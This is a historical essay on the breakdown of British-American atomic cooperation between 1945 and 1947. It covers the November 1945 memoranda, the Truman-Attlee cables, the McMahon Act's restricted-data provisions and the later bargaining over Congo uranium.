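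The missing copy explains less than it seems to. Stimson had the photocopy before the bombing of Hiroshima, so the American government knew of the promise while it still had time to honour or renounce it. But nobody in charge of American atomic policy had helped to make the promise or felt bound by it.

### Two papers in November 1945

Clement Attlee replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, so by the end of the war neither of the leaders who had met at Hyde Park was in office. The Americans then told the British that the United States would have to stop supplying information until the two governments had made new arrangements. According to *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of Truman's memoirs published in 1956, Attlee later gave this as his reason for travelling to Washington in November.

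Britain had decided to start its own atomic programme before the meeting and wanted ore and industrial know-how for it. The Americans were more concerned with international control of atomic energy, and Congress was considering a law on its control at home. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves tentatively suggested that the United States might go on making the explosive material but store it as metal bars rather than assemble it into bombs. Inspectors could see the bars once a system of international inspection existed. Bush and Groves understood that the first conference would include only Truman, Attlee, the Canadian prime minister Mackenzie King, and the American and British foreign ministers. They asked to attend, along with the Secretary of War, if the British brought in anyone else to discuss atomic energy.

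The public result was a declaration in favour of a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Truman read it out at a White House news conference on the morning of 15 November 1945, with Attlee and King beside him and congressional leaders around his desk (Truman Library, 1945). The government later printed the declaration in its treaty series.

Sir John Anderson and Robert Patterson discussed what the three countries owed one another at a smaller meeting. Anderson had drafted the Quebec Agreement and had come to Washington with Attlee, and Patterson was Stimson's successor as Secretary of War. Their assistants, including Groves and Patterson's adviser George Harrison, also took part. The group produced two papers, both secret and dated 16 November.

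Truman, Attlee and King signed the shorter one. It has only three points:

- The signatories desired "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy" among the three countries.
- The Combined Policy Committee and the Combined Development Trust should continue in a suitable form.
- The committee should recommend arrangements for this purpose.

Groves and Anderson signed the longer paper, which was addressed to the committee's chairman and listed points for an agreement to replace the one made at Quebec. In this paper the same phrase, "full and effective cooperation", applied only to basic scientific research. Groves and Anderson agreed that cooperation on the development, design, construction and operation of plants was desirable in principle, but left it to ad hoc arrangements that the committee would have to approve as mutually advantageous.

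Britain's position on plants was therefore much the same as in 1943. Committee decisions required agreement, so the Americans could refuse any request and still say they favoured cooperation. The test had also become slightly harder for Britain to meet. Under the Quebec Agreement, an arrangement on plants had to help finish the project quickly, but now it had to benefit both sides, and in 1945 the United States had little to learn from Britain about building plants.

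Groves and Anderson's draft also replaced the *Quebec Agreement*'s requirement of mutual consent to use the bomb with "prior consultation" among the three governments. Britain could state its objections, but the Americans would then decide. The Americans probably wanted the change because Congress still did not know about the British veto, and any new agreement might become public.

Anderson gave up this veto for promises of technical cooperation that turned out to be worth very little. He may have thought that Britain could never use it. The successor agreement was never completed, so the Quebec rule formally remained in force until January 1948. By the end of 1950 Britain was relying on Truman's word. In Washington that December, Truman told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large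 (Jessup)*, records that Attlee asked whether they should put this in writing and that Truman said no, because a man's word should be enough. Jessup noted that the official account of the meetings left out the exchange.

### What the committee made of them

The Combined Policy Committee took up both papers on 4 December 1945. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* show an early disagreement about the status of the longer one, the Groves–Anderson memorandum. Patterson called it a preliminary working paper, explaining that there had not been time to prepare a formal agreement during Attlee's visit. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, understood it as general guidance for the committee on how to carry out the leaders' wishes.

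Halifax may have been unwise to give the memorandum that much weight. If it was guidance, the leaders' broad phrase had to be read in light of a text that guaranteed cooperation only in basic research, whereas the British could rely on the phrase alone if the memorandum was just a working paper. Five months later, Truman's reading of the phrase matched the memorandum's narrower wording, even though his own Secretary of War had called the memorandum preliminary.

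Patterson also told the committee that the new agreement would replace the Quebec Agreement entirely, including the article on commercial uses. The committee appointed Groves, the British diplomat Roger Makins and a Canadian to draft it, and decided that it should be an executive agreement in the form of a memorandum for signature. This would again have left Britain with a promise from the president alone, although Congress was by then drafting a law on the same subject.

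Cooperation on uranium met no such difficulty at the same meeting. Groves reported that the Combined Development Trust was trying to get control of deposits and supplies wherever they might be, and Halifax, Bush and the Secretary of State, James Byrnes, agreed that it should continue. The Americans needed British help to buy ore, but not to design plants.

The draft that went to the committee early in 1946, which Arneson describes as American, was surprisingly favourable to Britain. It provided for full and effective cooperation in exchanging the information each government required for its own atomic programme. Truman and Attlee would also exchange letters agreeing that Britain should be free to develop atomic energy for industrial and commercial purposes. If Britain's programme included large plants, Britain would therefore have had a claim to information about such plants.

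### The United Nations objection

When the committee considered the draft on 15 February 1946, the American members said that it could not legally be kept secret. Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement made after the Charter came into force in October 1945, and the UN Secretariat then publishes it. The Quebec Agreement, which the draft was meant to replace, was exempt because it predated the Charter. The Americans asked how publication would affect the negotiations on international control.

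This argument had some merit. The three governments had just asked the United Nations to find a way to prevent the military use of atomic energy. If they had then published an agreement to help one another build plants for making bomb material, the Soviet Union would have had good grounds for calling the proposal insincere.

Meanwhile Britain announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium, for research and for eventual industrial or military use. Arneson reports that this made American officials question whether they should help build such reactors in a country that would be so exposed to attack in another war. This objection was unrelated to registration. The Americans had other reasons to be wary that spring, including a restrictive atomic energy bill before Congress and the arrest in March of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union.

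The British tried to get round Article 102 by proposing that, instead of making a new agreement, the three governments cooperate on the basis of conclusions recorded in the committee's minutes until the United Nations talks produced a result. At the meeting of 15 April, the American members replied that this would still change the basis of cooperation laid down at Quebec, so they would still have to report it. The Canadian member supported them. The British members said that this left the leaders' November memorandum without effect, that cooperation was neither full nor effective, and that Britain was not getting the information it needed. The Americans answered that nothing should be done to endanger the United Nations talks. The committee then referred the matter to the governments.

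The American legal argument was weaker than it sounded. An unregistered agreement is not void, but its parties cannot invoke it before the United Nations. The leaders' memorandum of 16 November also came after the Charter took effect, and they had kept it secret. Either it was not an international agreement, in which case Britain had been promised very little, or the three governments had already ignored the registration rule. In January 1948, when the Americans wanted British uranium, the partners recorded their *modus vivendi* as an agreed minute of the Combined Policy Committee, which is close to what Britain had proposed in April 1946.

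So the Americans were willing to accept a committee minute once they had a strong enough reason to want one, which suggests that Article 102 was not the main obstacle. This doesn't prove that they were insincere in 1946, because by 1948 hopes for international control had faded and publicity would have done less damage.

Attlee did not share the American faith in the talks. DFAT's *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers*, from Australia's foreign ministry, records him telling Commonwealth prime ministers in 1946 that he was inclined to be sceptical about control through international inspectors and thought any system would have to be built up in stages. Under the American argument, Britain would postpone its programme for a scheme its prime minister doubted would work, while the United States, which already had the bomb, would keep its plants running.

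### The cables

Attlee appealed to Truman directly. His first cable reached Washington at 9.50 p.m. on 16 April, the day after the deadlock, according to the list of documents in the State Department's *Foreign policy aspects of United States development of atomic energy*. He argued that "full and effective cooperation" could mean nothing less than a full interchange of information and a fair division of the raw materials. The partners had put the big plants in the United States during the war, he said, so the engineering knowledge had accumulated there, and cooperation after the war would have to include sharing it.

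Truman replied on 20 April that the Quebec Agreement did not, in his view, oblige the United States to provide plant designs or help build and run plants after the war. Any such obligation would therefore have to come from the November memorandum, whose language he called "very general". He wrote that nobody had told him it was meant to commit the United States to help build another atomic plant: "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum." According to Arneson's summary, he took this language to cover only basic scientific information.

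Truman also thought that helping Britain build a plant would be "exceedingly unwise" for both countries. The three leaders had publicly called for international control on 15 November, and he did not want anyone to say that they had secretly agreed the next morning to help Britain build one.

Truman had good grounds for what he said about the Quebec Agreement, but in the passages of the cable that he later published, he did not mention Hyde Park, where Roosevelt had explicitly promised collaboration after the war.

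Truman's account of what he had known in November is plausible but incomplete. At a committee meeting before the Washington talks, the British said they were considering large plants for producing fissile material but had not reached a decision, according to minutes that the State Department also published. Harrison attended that meeting and was one of the Americans who then worked on the two November papers. Truman may well have signed without hearing of the British plans, but his officials had reason to expect that Britain would ask for help with plants, and they let him sign wording broad enough to include such help.

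Attlee also asked Mackenzie King to take a strong line on what the memorandum meant. King declined. Instead, his embassy wrote to the State Department on 29 April that Canada's understanding of the agreement was clear from its conduct, since it had given the Americans full information about all its atomic work. An American official was stationed permanently at Chalk River, where Canada was building its reactor. Acheson (1946), in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, thought that King had found a way to avoid offering any interpretation. Read literally, the letter favours the British, because if "full and effective cooperation" meant that Canada should open a reactor site to the Americans, it was hard to see why the Americans should share only basic science in return. But King would not say so, and Britain and Canada, the committee's two junior partners,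 did not act together.

Attlee answered Truman on 6 June (Truman's memoirs give the date as 7 June), explaining that he had delayed his reply to consult King. His long cable was mostly about history. He wrote that British scientists had been among the first to explore the military uses of atomic energy, and that Roosevelt had proposed a joint effort in 1941. Britain, he said, had agreed to support the work in America "in the confident belief" that it would have free use of the resulting knowledge, and had meanwhile concentrated on projects such as radar and jet propulsion.

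Attlee's best argument was that Britain had accepted a division of labour that put all the large plants in the United States, which was now refusing to share what it had learned from them. It was his best because it did not depend on any one phrase. One can object that wartime Britain could hardly have afforded the plants anyway, but Roosevelt had accepted wording in the Quebec Agreement that explained the American share of production "as the result of a wise division of war effort".

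Attlee then wrote that the British had made clear during the committee's drafting that their programme would include large plants, and that the subcommittee had still produced a text providing for full cooperation. He was surprised that the American government would not sign a new agreement, proceed on the old ones, or let cooperation continue administratively. He saw no conflict with the declaration on international control. The three countries could keep working together until a wider system replaced their partnership, as they still did on raw materials, and he asked why they should abandon only the sharing of information. *Pages 15-20 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), an archive's description of what appears to be this cable in Truman's files, indicates that he also mentioned a bill that had passed the Senate, presumably the atomic energy bill.

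Truman seems never to have answered Attlee. In his memoirs he says he could send no "immediate reply" because he could not state any policy to Britain until Congress had acted. He then describes signing the McMahon Act on 1 August and does not mention a later reply. Arneson's account of the correspondence also ends in stalemate before turning to uranium. A brief acknowledgement may have gone to London, but neither man records any response to Attlee's arguments.

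### Was it a broken promise?

The British case is strongest on Hyde Park, where Roosevelt promised that collaboration would continue until both governments agreed to end it. Britain never agreed. Whatever "full collaboration" included, it must have meant more than the Americans were willing to provide by the spring of 1946. In June 1947 the British Foreign Secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, that people in London felt the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park agreements. The complaint about Quebec is less convincing, at least regarding plants.

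One can argue, however, that these were loose understandings between particular men and could not bind their successors. That fits much of what happened to the aide-mémoire, which Roosevelt hid from his own atomic advisers, but it fits the November memorandum less well, because Truman signed that himself five months before he refused to apply it as Attlee expected.

The vagueness of the November memorandum is a better defence of Truman's conduct. It expressed a desire for cooperation and asked a committee for recommendations, but fell short of obliging the United States to hand over blueprints. Attlee read a great deal into its three short points, but Truman was wrong to treat them as limited to basic science, since they covered "the field of atomic energy".

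Vague wording does not fully explain why the collaboration ended, since the partners had a chance to write down what the leaders meant. By February 1946 they had a draft under which each government would receive the information its programme needed. The American members declined to accept it, and declined again when the British offered to accept a minute instead. The United States had not clearly promised Britain the designs of its plants, but it had promised to keep collaborating. It stopped without British consent because its officials no longer thought that sharing served American interests.

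Douglas reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* that he had replied to Bevin that the US government was bound by the express terms of its atomic energy legislation. He did not argue with Bevin about the meaning of the wartime agreements.

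## How the McMahon Act ended the exchange

The McMahon Act, which Douglas cited to Bevin, grew out of an American argument about whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy. Relations with Britain had little to do with it, and the act's sponsor later said he had not known what the United States had promised its partners.

### A bill about civilian control

Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted the first bill, based largely on earlier work by Bush and Conant. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it in October 1945. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter from a history of American secrecy rules, the main objections were that the bill gave the military too much control and that its security provisions were too strict. Scientists who had worked on the bomb at Chicago and Oak Ridge led the opposition.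 The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that they formed organisations and campaigned for fuller hearings, with general public support. The scientists wanted civilian control, less secrecy and more international cooperation.

Brien McMahon, a new Democratic senator from Connecticut who chaired the Senate's Special Committee on Atomic Energy, introduced a rival bill on 20 December 1945 that would put a civilian commission in charge of the whole programme. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry Wellerstein began for the reference site The President and the Bomb, describes the bill's first version as close to the views of the Manhattan Project scientists, with a strong emphasis on research and openness.

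McMahon's draft divided atomic knowledge into two kinds. Anyone could circulate "basic scientific information", which meant theoretical knowledge and the results scientists could achieve. The government would restrict "related technical information", which meant the processes and techniques for achieving those results. For example, a physicist could have published how neutrons behave in uranium, but not how to build a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel.

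The Americans had made much the same distinction in December 1942, when they offered the British research results on plutonium but no plant designs. So even McMahon's first draft would have restricted plant designs, which Britain most wanted in 1946, though it might have left officials more freedom to make exceptions for an ally.

The committee abandoned the distinction as it worked on the bill. One witness, W. H. Davis, told the senators in January 1946 that in his experience basic knowledge and practical know-how "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Senator Johnson said the scientists' own testimony showed that nobody could separate the peaceful uses of atomic energy from the military ones, and that a country that made plutonium while generating power was 75 per cent of the way to a weapon. Groves had argued similarly the previous November that the hardest part of the Manhattan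 Project was obtaining the uranium or plutonium, not building the bomb. If that was right, a law that protected weapon secrets would also have to cover reactors and fuel, and the final Act did.

The scientists got most of what they wanted on civilian control. The Act gave the programme to an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, and gave the armed forces only a liaison committee that could take its complaints to the president through the service secretaries. But the scientists lost on secrecy. *The President and the Bomb* lists the heavy punishments for distributing secrets as one of the last-minute changes that frustrated them.

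### The spy case

While Congress was considering the bill, the public learned that Soviet agents had penetrated the Canadian part of the atomic project. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected in September 1945 with documents about the spy ring. The Canadian, British and American governments had kept the case secret for five months.

| Date | The bill | The spy case |
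|---|---|---|
| 5 September 1945 | | Gouzenko leaves the Soviet embassy with the documents |
| October 1945 | May and Johnson introduce the War Department's bill | |
| 20 December 1945 | McMahon introduces his bill | |
| 22 January–14 February 1946 | The Senate committee hears witnesses | |
| 15 February 1946 | | Mackenzie King announces the case in Ottawa |
| 18–27 February 1946 | The committee hears more witnesses, including Groves | |
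| 4 March 1946 | | Police in London arrest Alan Nunn May |
| 1 May 1946 | | A British court sentences Nunn May to ten years in prison |
| 1 June 1946 | The Senate passes the bill | |
| 20 July 1946 | The House passes an amended version | |
| 1 August 1946 | Truman signs the Act | |

King said only that secrets had gone to a foreign power. The American columnist Drew Pearson named Russia the same day in *Russia is named principal in atomic bomb intrigue*, and reminded his readers that Canada was one of three countries guarding the secrets of the atom. The Royal Commission (1946) that investigated the affair kept it in the news with interim reports on 2 and 15 March. The two judges in charge, Taschereau and Kellock (1946), dated their full report 27 June, between the Senate and House votes on the McMahon Act.

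King's announcement on 15 February came at a bad time for Britain. That day the Combined Policy Committee was discussing the draft agreement under which each partner would have received the information its programme needed. Nunn May's arrest made things worse, because he was a British physicist who had worked at the Montreal Laboratory and visited the American reactor laboratory in Chicago. He had given the Soviet Union reports and small samples of uranium. Americans who wanted to argue that sharing with allies meant sharing with Moscow could now cite his case.

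But the spy case came too late to explain all of the Act's restrictions. In January, before the public knew about Gouzenko, Davis had questioned whether anyone could separate basic knowledge from know-how, and Johnson had argued that the peaceful uses of atomic energy were inseparable from the military ones. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* notes that Congress also doubted whether the Espionage Act of 1917 was strong enough to protect atomic information, and says the news from Canada reinforced that worry. The case probably did more to make the McMahon Act's penalties severe than to widen the range of information it covered.

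### Restricted data

Section 10 of the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a legal category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to generate power. Specialists later called such information "born classified" because it was restricted from the moment someone produced it, without an official having to classify it. The Atomic Energy Commission could remove data from the category only by deciding that publishing them would not harm "the common defense and security".

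This exception was of little use to an ally. Britain needed the Americans to show the designs of the Hanford reactors to British engineers without publishing them or sharing them with anyone else, as the two countries had done with other secrets during the war. The Act had no category for information that was safe to share with Britain but not with the Soviet Union.

The penalties for passing on restricted data depended on the person's state of mind:

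- Someone who intended to injure the United States faced death or life imprisonment, if the jury recommended it.
- Someone who intended to give an advantage to any foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000.
- Someone who merely had reason to believe that the data would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage faced up to ten years and a fine of up to $10,000.

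In the act, "any foreign nation" included Britain and Canada. An American engineer who gave a British colleague the plans of a plutonium plant would have had reason to believe that Britain would benefit. He could have been executed only if he also meant to harm the United States, and only the attorney general could order a prosecution, but few people would have wanted to rely on those protections.

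The McMahon Act's ban on international exchange mentions only the industrial uses of atomic energy. The Commission could not exchange information about these with other nations until Congress declared by joint resolution that "effective and enforceable international safeguards" against the destructive use of atomic energy existed. For weapons, the obstacle was the rule on restricted data, together with the Commission's general duty to control such data to protect the common defence. A determined lawyer could have argued that telling Britain something useful about weapons would strengthen the common defence, but this argument would have helped only an administration that wanted to share.

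Other sections blocked practical help. The Commission could not supply fissionable material to a foreign government, and Americans could not "directly or indirectly" engage in producing it abroad, which would have barred an American company from helping to build a British reactor. The rules on uranium ore were looser. The Commission could buy ore, and could license its export unless it thought a shipment would harm American security. The partners could therefore keep buying ore together, the part of the wartime arrangement that the Americans still needed.

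The Act's text does not give 1 January 1947 as its starting date, although writers often do. That was the day the Commission took over the Army's plants and laboratories, but the criminal penalties for disclosure did not depend on the handover.

### What happened to the earlier agreements

The Act allowed for agreements with other countries, but not for those that Roosevelt and Truman had already made. Section 8 defined an "international arrangement" as a treaty approved by the Senate or an international agreement "hereafter approved by the Congress". Any such arrangement made after the Act became law would override conflicting provisions of the Act.

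The Quebec Agreement did not qualify. The Senate had never approved it, and Congress could not have approved it "hereafter" without first learning that it existed. The agreement also dated from 1943, so it could not have overridden the Act even if it had met the definition. The Hyde Park aide-mémoire and the memorandum of November 1945 were in the same position. The definition in section 8 also governs the Act's statement of purpose, so the commitment there to an administration consistent with "international arrangements made by the United States" did not protect them.

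A treaty would have helped Britain more, though perhaps only slightly. If the Senate had approved the Quebec Agreement as a treaty in 1943, it would have met the Act's definition of an international arrangement, but only arrangements made after the Act could override it. Britain would have had to rely on an instruction that the Commission give "maximum effect" to the policies in international arrangements, and it is unclear whether this applied to treaties that predated the Act.

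Section 8 left Britain one way to regain access. A new agreement approved by Congress could have restored the whole exchange at any time, without an amendment to the Act. The president had made the wartime promises without Congress, but he now needed its approval to renew them.

### Why Congress made no exception for Britain

Congress knew that Britain and Canada had been partners in the project, since its leaders had attended Truman's joint announcement with Attlee and King in November 1945. But it had not seen the text of the promises, which included a British veto over the use of the bomb, so the senators had no reason to think that a general ban on exchange would conflict with an American commitment. This explains why the Act contains no exception for existing agreements, though Congress might not have written one even if it had known.

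Fear of espionage made sharing harder to defend, particularly after Nunn May's arrest. It was not an entirely logical reason to cut off Britain, since Soviet agents could recruit Americans too, but the atomic spies newspapers were reporting on in the spring of 1946 had worked in Canada.

Many Americans also believed that they could keep the bomb to themselves for a long time. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as much as twenty years to build one, but it took only four. In *Security, Loyalty, and Science* (1950), quoted in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Walter Gellhorn suggested that people had great faith in keeping secrets partly because the government had so successfully kept this one from them. The longer Americans expected their monopoly to last, the more they stood to lose by sharing it with another government. But this was a weaker reason for excluding Britain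 than for excluding anyone else, because British scientists had helped design the bomb at Los Alamos and already knew a great deal about it.

Hopes for control by the United Nations affected the wording of the Act. Congress declared that it wanted to share information about industrial uses on a reciprocal basis once reliable safeguards were possible, so formally it was postponing exchange rather than refusing it. But the safeguards would need Soviet agreement, so Britain, a wartime partner, would have to wait, like every neutral country, for the United States to reach a settlement with the country Americans most feared. Some senators may have expected a short wait in early 1946, but by the end of the year there was little reason to expect one.

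The administration had plenty of opportunities to tell Congress about the agreements and ask for an exception. Patterson, who sat on the Combined Policy Committee, testified on McMahon's bill in February 1946, and so did Groves, who had negotiated the longer of the two November papers with Anderson. Both men knew the terms of the Quebec Agreement. One sentence exempting existing arrangements with Britain and Canada would have left the decision to the president.

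There were obvious reasons not to tell Congress about the Quebec Agreement. It gave a foreign government a veto over the use of an American weapon. Disclosing it would also have raised the question of how secret atomic cooperation fitted with a public appeal for international control, a question the Americans were using Article 102 to avoid. And by April Truman did not want to give Britain the plant designs anyway, as he told Attlee on the 20th, six weeks before the Senate voted.

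The Americans had stopped supplying information after the war and had refused to sign a new agreement before the McMahon Act existed, so the Act did not cause the break of 1946. But it made the break harder to reverse, because Truman or a successor could have reversed a presidential refusal with a cable, whereas reversing the Act required Congress. The desire for civilian control produced the bill, and alarm about secrets made its information clauses severe. The administration then stayed silent, probably because few people in it wanted an exception for Britain, and the best chance of one was lost.

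Attlee later put more of the blame on Congress, telling the House of Commons in April 1954 that he believed the Truman administration had been "fully prepared" to carry out its agreements and that the Senate had prevented it. This is hard to reconcile with Truman's cable, and blaming the Senate helped Attlee defend himself against Churchill's charge that his government had abandoned the Quebec Agreement. But he had a good answer on who should have told Congress. He asked how he could have known that the American government had not informed McMahon about an agreement that the bill affected.

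### What McMahon said in 1952

Histories of the period often repeat a remark by McMahon that there would have been no McMahon Act if he had known of the Quebec Agreement. The source is Churchill. According to Hansard (1954), the official record of the British Parliament, he told the Commons on 5 April 1954 that he had shown McMahon the agreement two years earlier. He said McMahon immediately replied that the Act would never have existed if he and his colleagues had seen it. Nine days later, Churchill gave the place and date of the conversation as the British Embassy in Washington on 8 January 1952 (Hansard, 1954). When a Labour member asked whether he considered his summary of the conversation accurate, Churchill avoided the question by complaining about how the member had submitted it.

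Churchill's account is imperfect evidence. He gave it during a furious party argument, and the remark he reported, from a private conversation with a man who had since died, supported his side. He had some corroboration in a public statement by McMahon, which he read to the Commons. In it McMahon said that "due to a series of unfortunate circumstances" nobody had told him or his committee the nature of the wartime agreements when they framed the law in 1946, and that Congress might now reconsider the whole situation with all the facts before it.

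Churchill said that McMahon had made this statement a few weeks after their meeting, on the occasion of Britain's successful atomic test in Australia. He must have been wrong about the occasion, because Britain tested its bomb in October 1952 and McMahon had died in July. McMahon was probably responding to the news that Britain planned a test, since the statement refers to a British explosion as still to come. Despite Churchill's mistake, the statement confirms that the committee worked without knowing the terms of the agreements. But McMahon did not repeat in public the much stronger claim that there would have been no Act.

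Taken literally, that claim is implausible. Congress was going to pass some law on atomic energy in 1946, because it had to decide who would own the plants and the bombs, and the Quebec Agreement had no bearing on that. A more reasonable version is that the Act would have contained an exception for Britain and Canada. McMahon might well have supported one, but he would still have had to get it through the Senate in the months after Nunn May's arrest, and then through the House, where the War Department's stricter bill had started out with strong support.

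When the Joint Committee learned of the agreement in 1947, its leading members were angry about the British veto and wanted it removed. They might have reacted the same way a year earlier, and Britain would then have lost the veto without regaining the exchange. McMahon belonged to that committee, so he almost certainly knew of the agreement before 1952. He may have been sincere about what he would have done, or he may have been polite to a visiting prime minister whose country was about to have its own bomb.

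Making the agreement public would have improved Britain's chances of keeping its facilities, because Congress would have had to decide openly whether to keep a promise to Britain. But Churchill overstated the case when he told the Commons that, if the agreement had been public, it was "very unlikely" that Britain would have lost them. The administration opposed giving Britain plant designs, and it is difficult to see who in Washington would have argued for sharing them.

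### The British scientists still in America

Most of the British Mission had left Los Alamos before Truman signed the Act. Peierls went home around the beginning of 1946. Fuchs left in June, after the Senate passed the bill but before the House did. Penney spent July in the Pacific, measuring the blast from American tests at Bikini Atoll. Ernest Titterton, a specialist in electronics, was the last to leave Los Alamos, in April 1947.

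According to an often-told story, the mission's remaining members lost access to papers they had written only days earlier. If that is true, the Americans went further than the Act required. One of its clauses let anyone the Manhattan Project had allowed to see restricted data keep seeing it while the FBI investigated his background, and it did not exclude foreigners. Titterton's long stay suggests that the Americans made some use of this clause.

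The scientists who had gone home still had what they remembered, but they could no longer ask their former colleagues to fill in the gaps. An American who answered a technical question by post now risked up to ten years in prison, even if he might have answered the same question in person in 1945.

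## Bargaining over uranium after the break, 1946–1950

The McMahon Act left the Americans free to keep buying uranium with Britain. They needed to because the best ore came from the Belgian Congo under a joint contract, and the United States couldn't take all of it without British agreement. For the next few years, ore was Britain's main bargaining asset.

### An equal share of the Congo ore

Britain had taken no share of this ore during the war. On 4 July 1945, at the meeting where Britain consented to the use of the bomb, the Combined Policy Committee decided that all the Combined Development Trust's uranium should go to American weapons while the war lasted. The British members pointed out that this would leave Britain without a reserve, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, and the committee noted the point.

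After the war, Britain asked for a better arrangement. In July 1946, the month the House passed the McMahon Act, the partners agreed to divide all new ore equally between Britain and the United States. Arneson describes this as an interim arrangement that left both sides free to seek a different division in later years. The Americans conceded half of the ore only three months after Truman had refused Attlee the plant designs. Britain had more leverage over the ore because it was a party to the contract, whereas only the Americans had the designs.

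An equal division greatly favoured Britain. The American reactors at Hanford were using uranium constantly, but Britain did not yet have a reactor making plutonium, so its share piled up. By the end of 1947 there were 3,250 long tons in Britain (a long ton is slightly more than a metric tonne). Britain held 1,350 of these for its own use and 1,900 for the Trust, so more than half of the stockpile belonged to the partners jointly.

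In September 1947, Secretary of State George Marshall told his colleagues that the United States was short of the uranium it needed, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1947). The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already recommended in March that Britain import no more uranium than it consumed and cut its stock to the lowest prudent reserve.

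Belgium got less from its uranium than Britain did, although the mine was in Belgium's colony. In February 1947 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, asked that Belgian scientists be allowed to visit the United States to study the industrial uses of atomic energy. The State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Belgium* (1947) cited the McMahon Act's ban on such exchange as the obstacle. Belgium's sales agreement with Britain and the United States promised it some cooperation later. In May the State Department (1947) acknowledged this obligation but thought American research had not yet reached the stage at which it would apply. Belgium had already committed its ore in return for this promise, and the Americans could decide when the cooperation was due.

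### Congress learns of the British veto

The McMahon Act had also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of senators and representatives, to oversee the programme. The new Atomic Energy Commission had to report its activities to this committee, including its ore purchases, so it could not keep the wartime agreements secret for long.

Early in 1947 the commissioners explained this to Roger Makins, a British diplomat who had helped draft the abortive agreement of 1946. David Lilienthal, the commission's incoming chairman, records in *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal)* that they thought the State Department should tell Congress first and had urged it to do so several times. They also told Makins that the law almost certainly forbade any exchange of vital information, whatever the British thought they had been promised.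 They suggested that it might be best to treat the wartime agreements as finished and make a new one about ore, which Congress would know about. Lilienthal described this suggestion as mere conversation, but the two governments did something very similar a year later.

Dean Acheson, then the State Department's second-ranking official, warned the British and Canadians on 3 February that Congress might have to be told. According to the State Department minutes, he promised to give them notice, as far as possible, so that they could inform their own parliaments at the same time.

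On 12 May 1947 the Joint Committee learned in closed session that Britain held a veto over the use of the American bomb. Two Republican senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, led the demands to end the veto. Hickenlooper chaired the committee. Vandenberg, another member, chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and the administration needed his support for almost everything it wanted to do abroad.

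The administration did not know whether the veto was still in force. At the September meeting James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, asked whether the United States was bound by the "alleged" agreement between Churchill and Roosevelt. Edmund Gullion, who handled atomic matters at the State Department, replied that the government admitted the agreements were valid but had never taken a definite position on whether they still applied. He added that the exchange of information "was largely held up on our decision", and that the McMahon Act "might be held to preclude" it. Gullion was more candid than Douglas had been in June, when Douglas cited the Act to Bevin as the reason for American conduct.

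### Uranium and the Marshall Plan

Britain was short of dollars in 1947, and the administration was preparing the Marshall Plan, a large programme of economic aid to Europe that would need Congress's approval. Some members of Congress saw a chance to trade aid for uranium.

Forrestal, who had become Secretary of Defense, met Vandenberg and Hickenlooper in mid-November with Robert Lovett, Acheson's successor. Lovett listed three aims: to scrap the veto and anything else embarrassing in the wartime agreements, to move most of the British stock to Canada or the United States, and to find more ore, with Britain keeping only what it needed for industry. Forrestal writes in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Vandenberg asked whether he could tell the Senate that strategic materials would be part of the return for American aid. Vandenberg also suggested that the United States might pay for these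 materials only while the recipients kept up their loan repayments. He was satisfied with Lovett's aims, but said that if the talks failed to achieve them he would feel bound to propose conditions on long-term aid to England.

The State Department opposed making aid depend on uranium. In September George Kennan, its head of policy planning, had warned that the United States would face the severest criticism if people learned that it was trading relief for atomic materials. Lovett gave more practical reasons on 24 November, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947). He argued that no British government would give up an asset of such political and military value for a sum that would barely affect its financial crisis. The threat would not work on other suppliers either, because South Africa was outside the Marshall Plan and had its own gold and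 dollars, while Belgium had dollars and was already selling its ore to the partners. The meeting accepted his view.

The British nevertheless knew about the pressure. On 6 December Lovett (1947), in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Secretary of State, in London*, asked Marshall to explain to Bevin that the Americans had brought the talks forward because some members of Congress were concerned about uranium in connection with the aid programme. Lovett told the British representatives much the same when the talks opened in Washington four days later. The Americans did not make aid conditional on ore, but they let Britain know that Congress might. Lovett may have meant this as a friendly warning, but it still gave a government that badly needed the money a strong reason to settle.

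### The modus vivendi

Before they could negotiate, the Americans had to agree among themselves on how much information to offer. At the meeting of 24 November, Lilienthal and the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer, Herbert Marks, worried that the State Department was proposing more than the McMahon Act allowed. Bush thought that much of what the British wanted could count as "basic scientific information", which the Act treated more leniently. Marks answered that Congress had written that clause to govern publication, not to authorise secret exchanges with allies. Forrestal was willing to defend any exchange that benefited the United States as promoting national security, one of the Act's stated purposes.

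Forrestal's argument prevailed, and those at the meeting agreed that some exchange would serve American security. Congress had not amended the Act since 1946, but the administration had become more willing to read it generously because it wanted something from Britain. Still, the State Department agreed not to offer information in return for ore, although Gullion pointed out that the British would then have little incentive to give up their stock.

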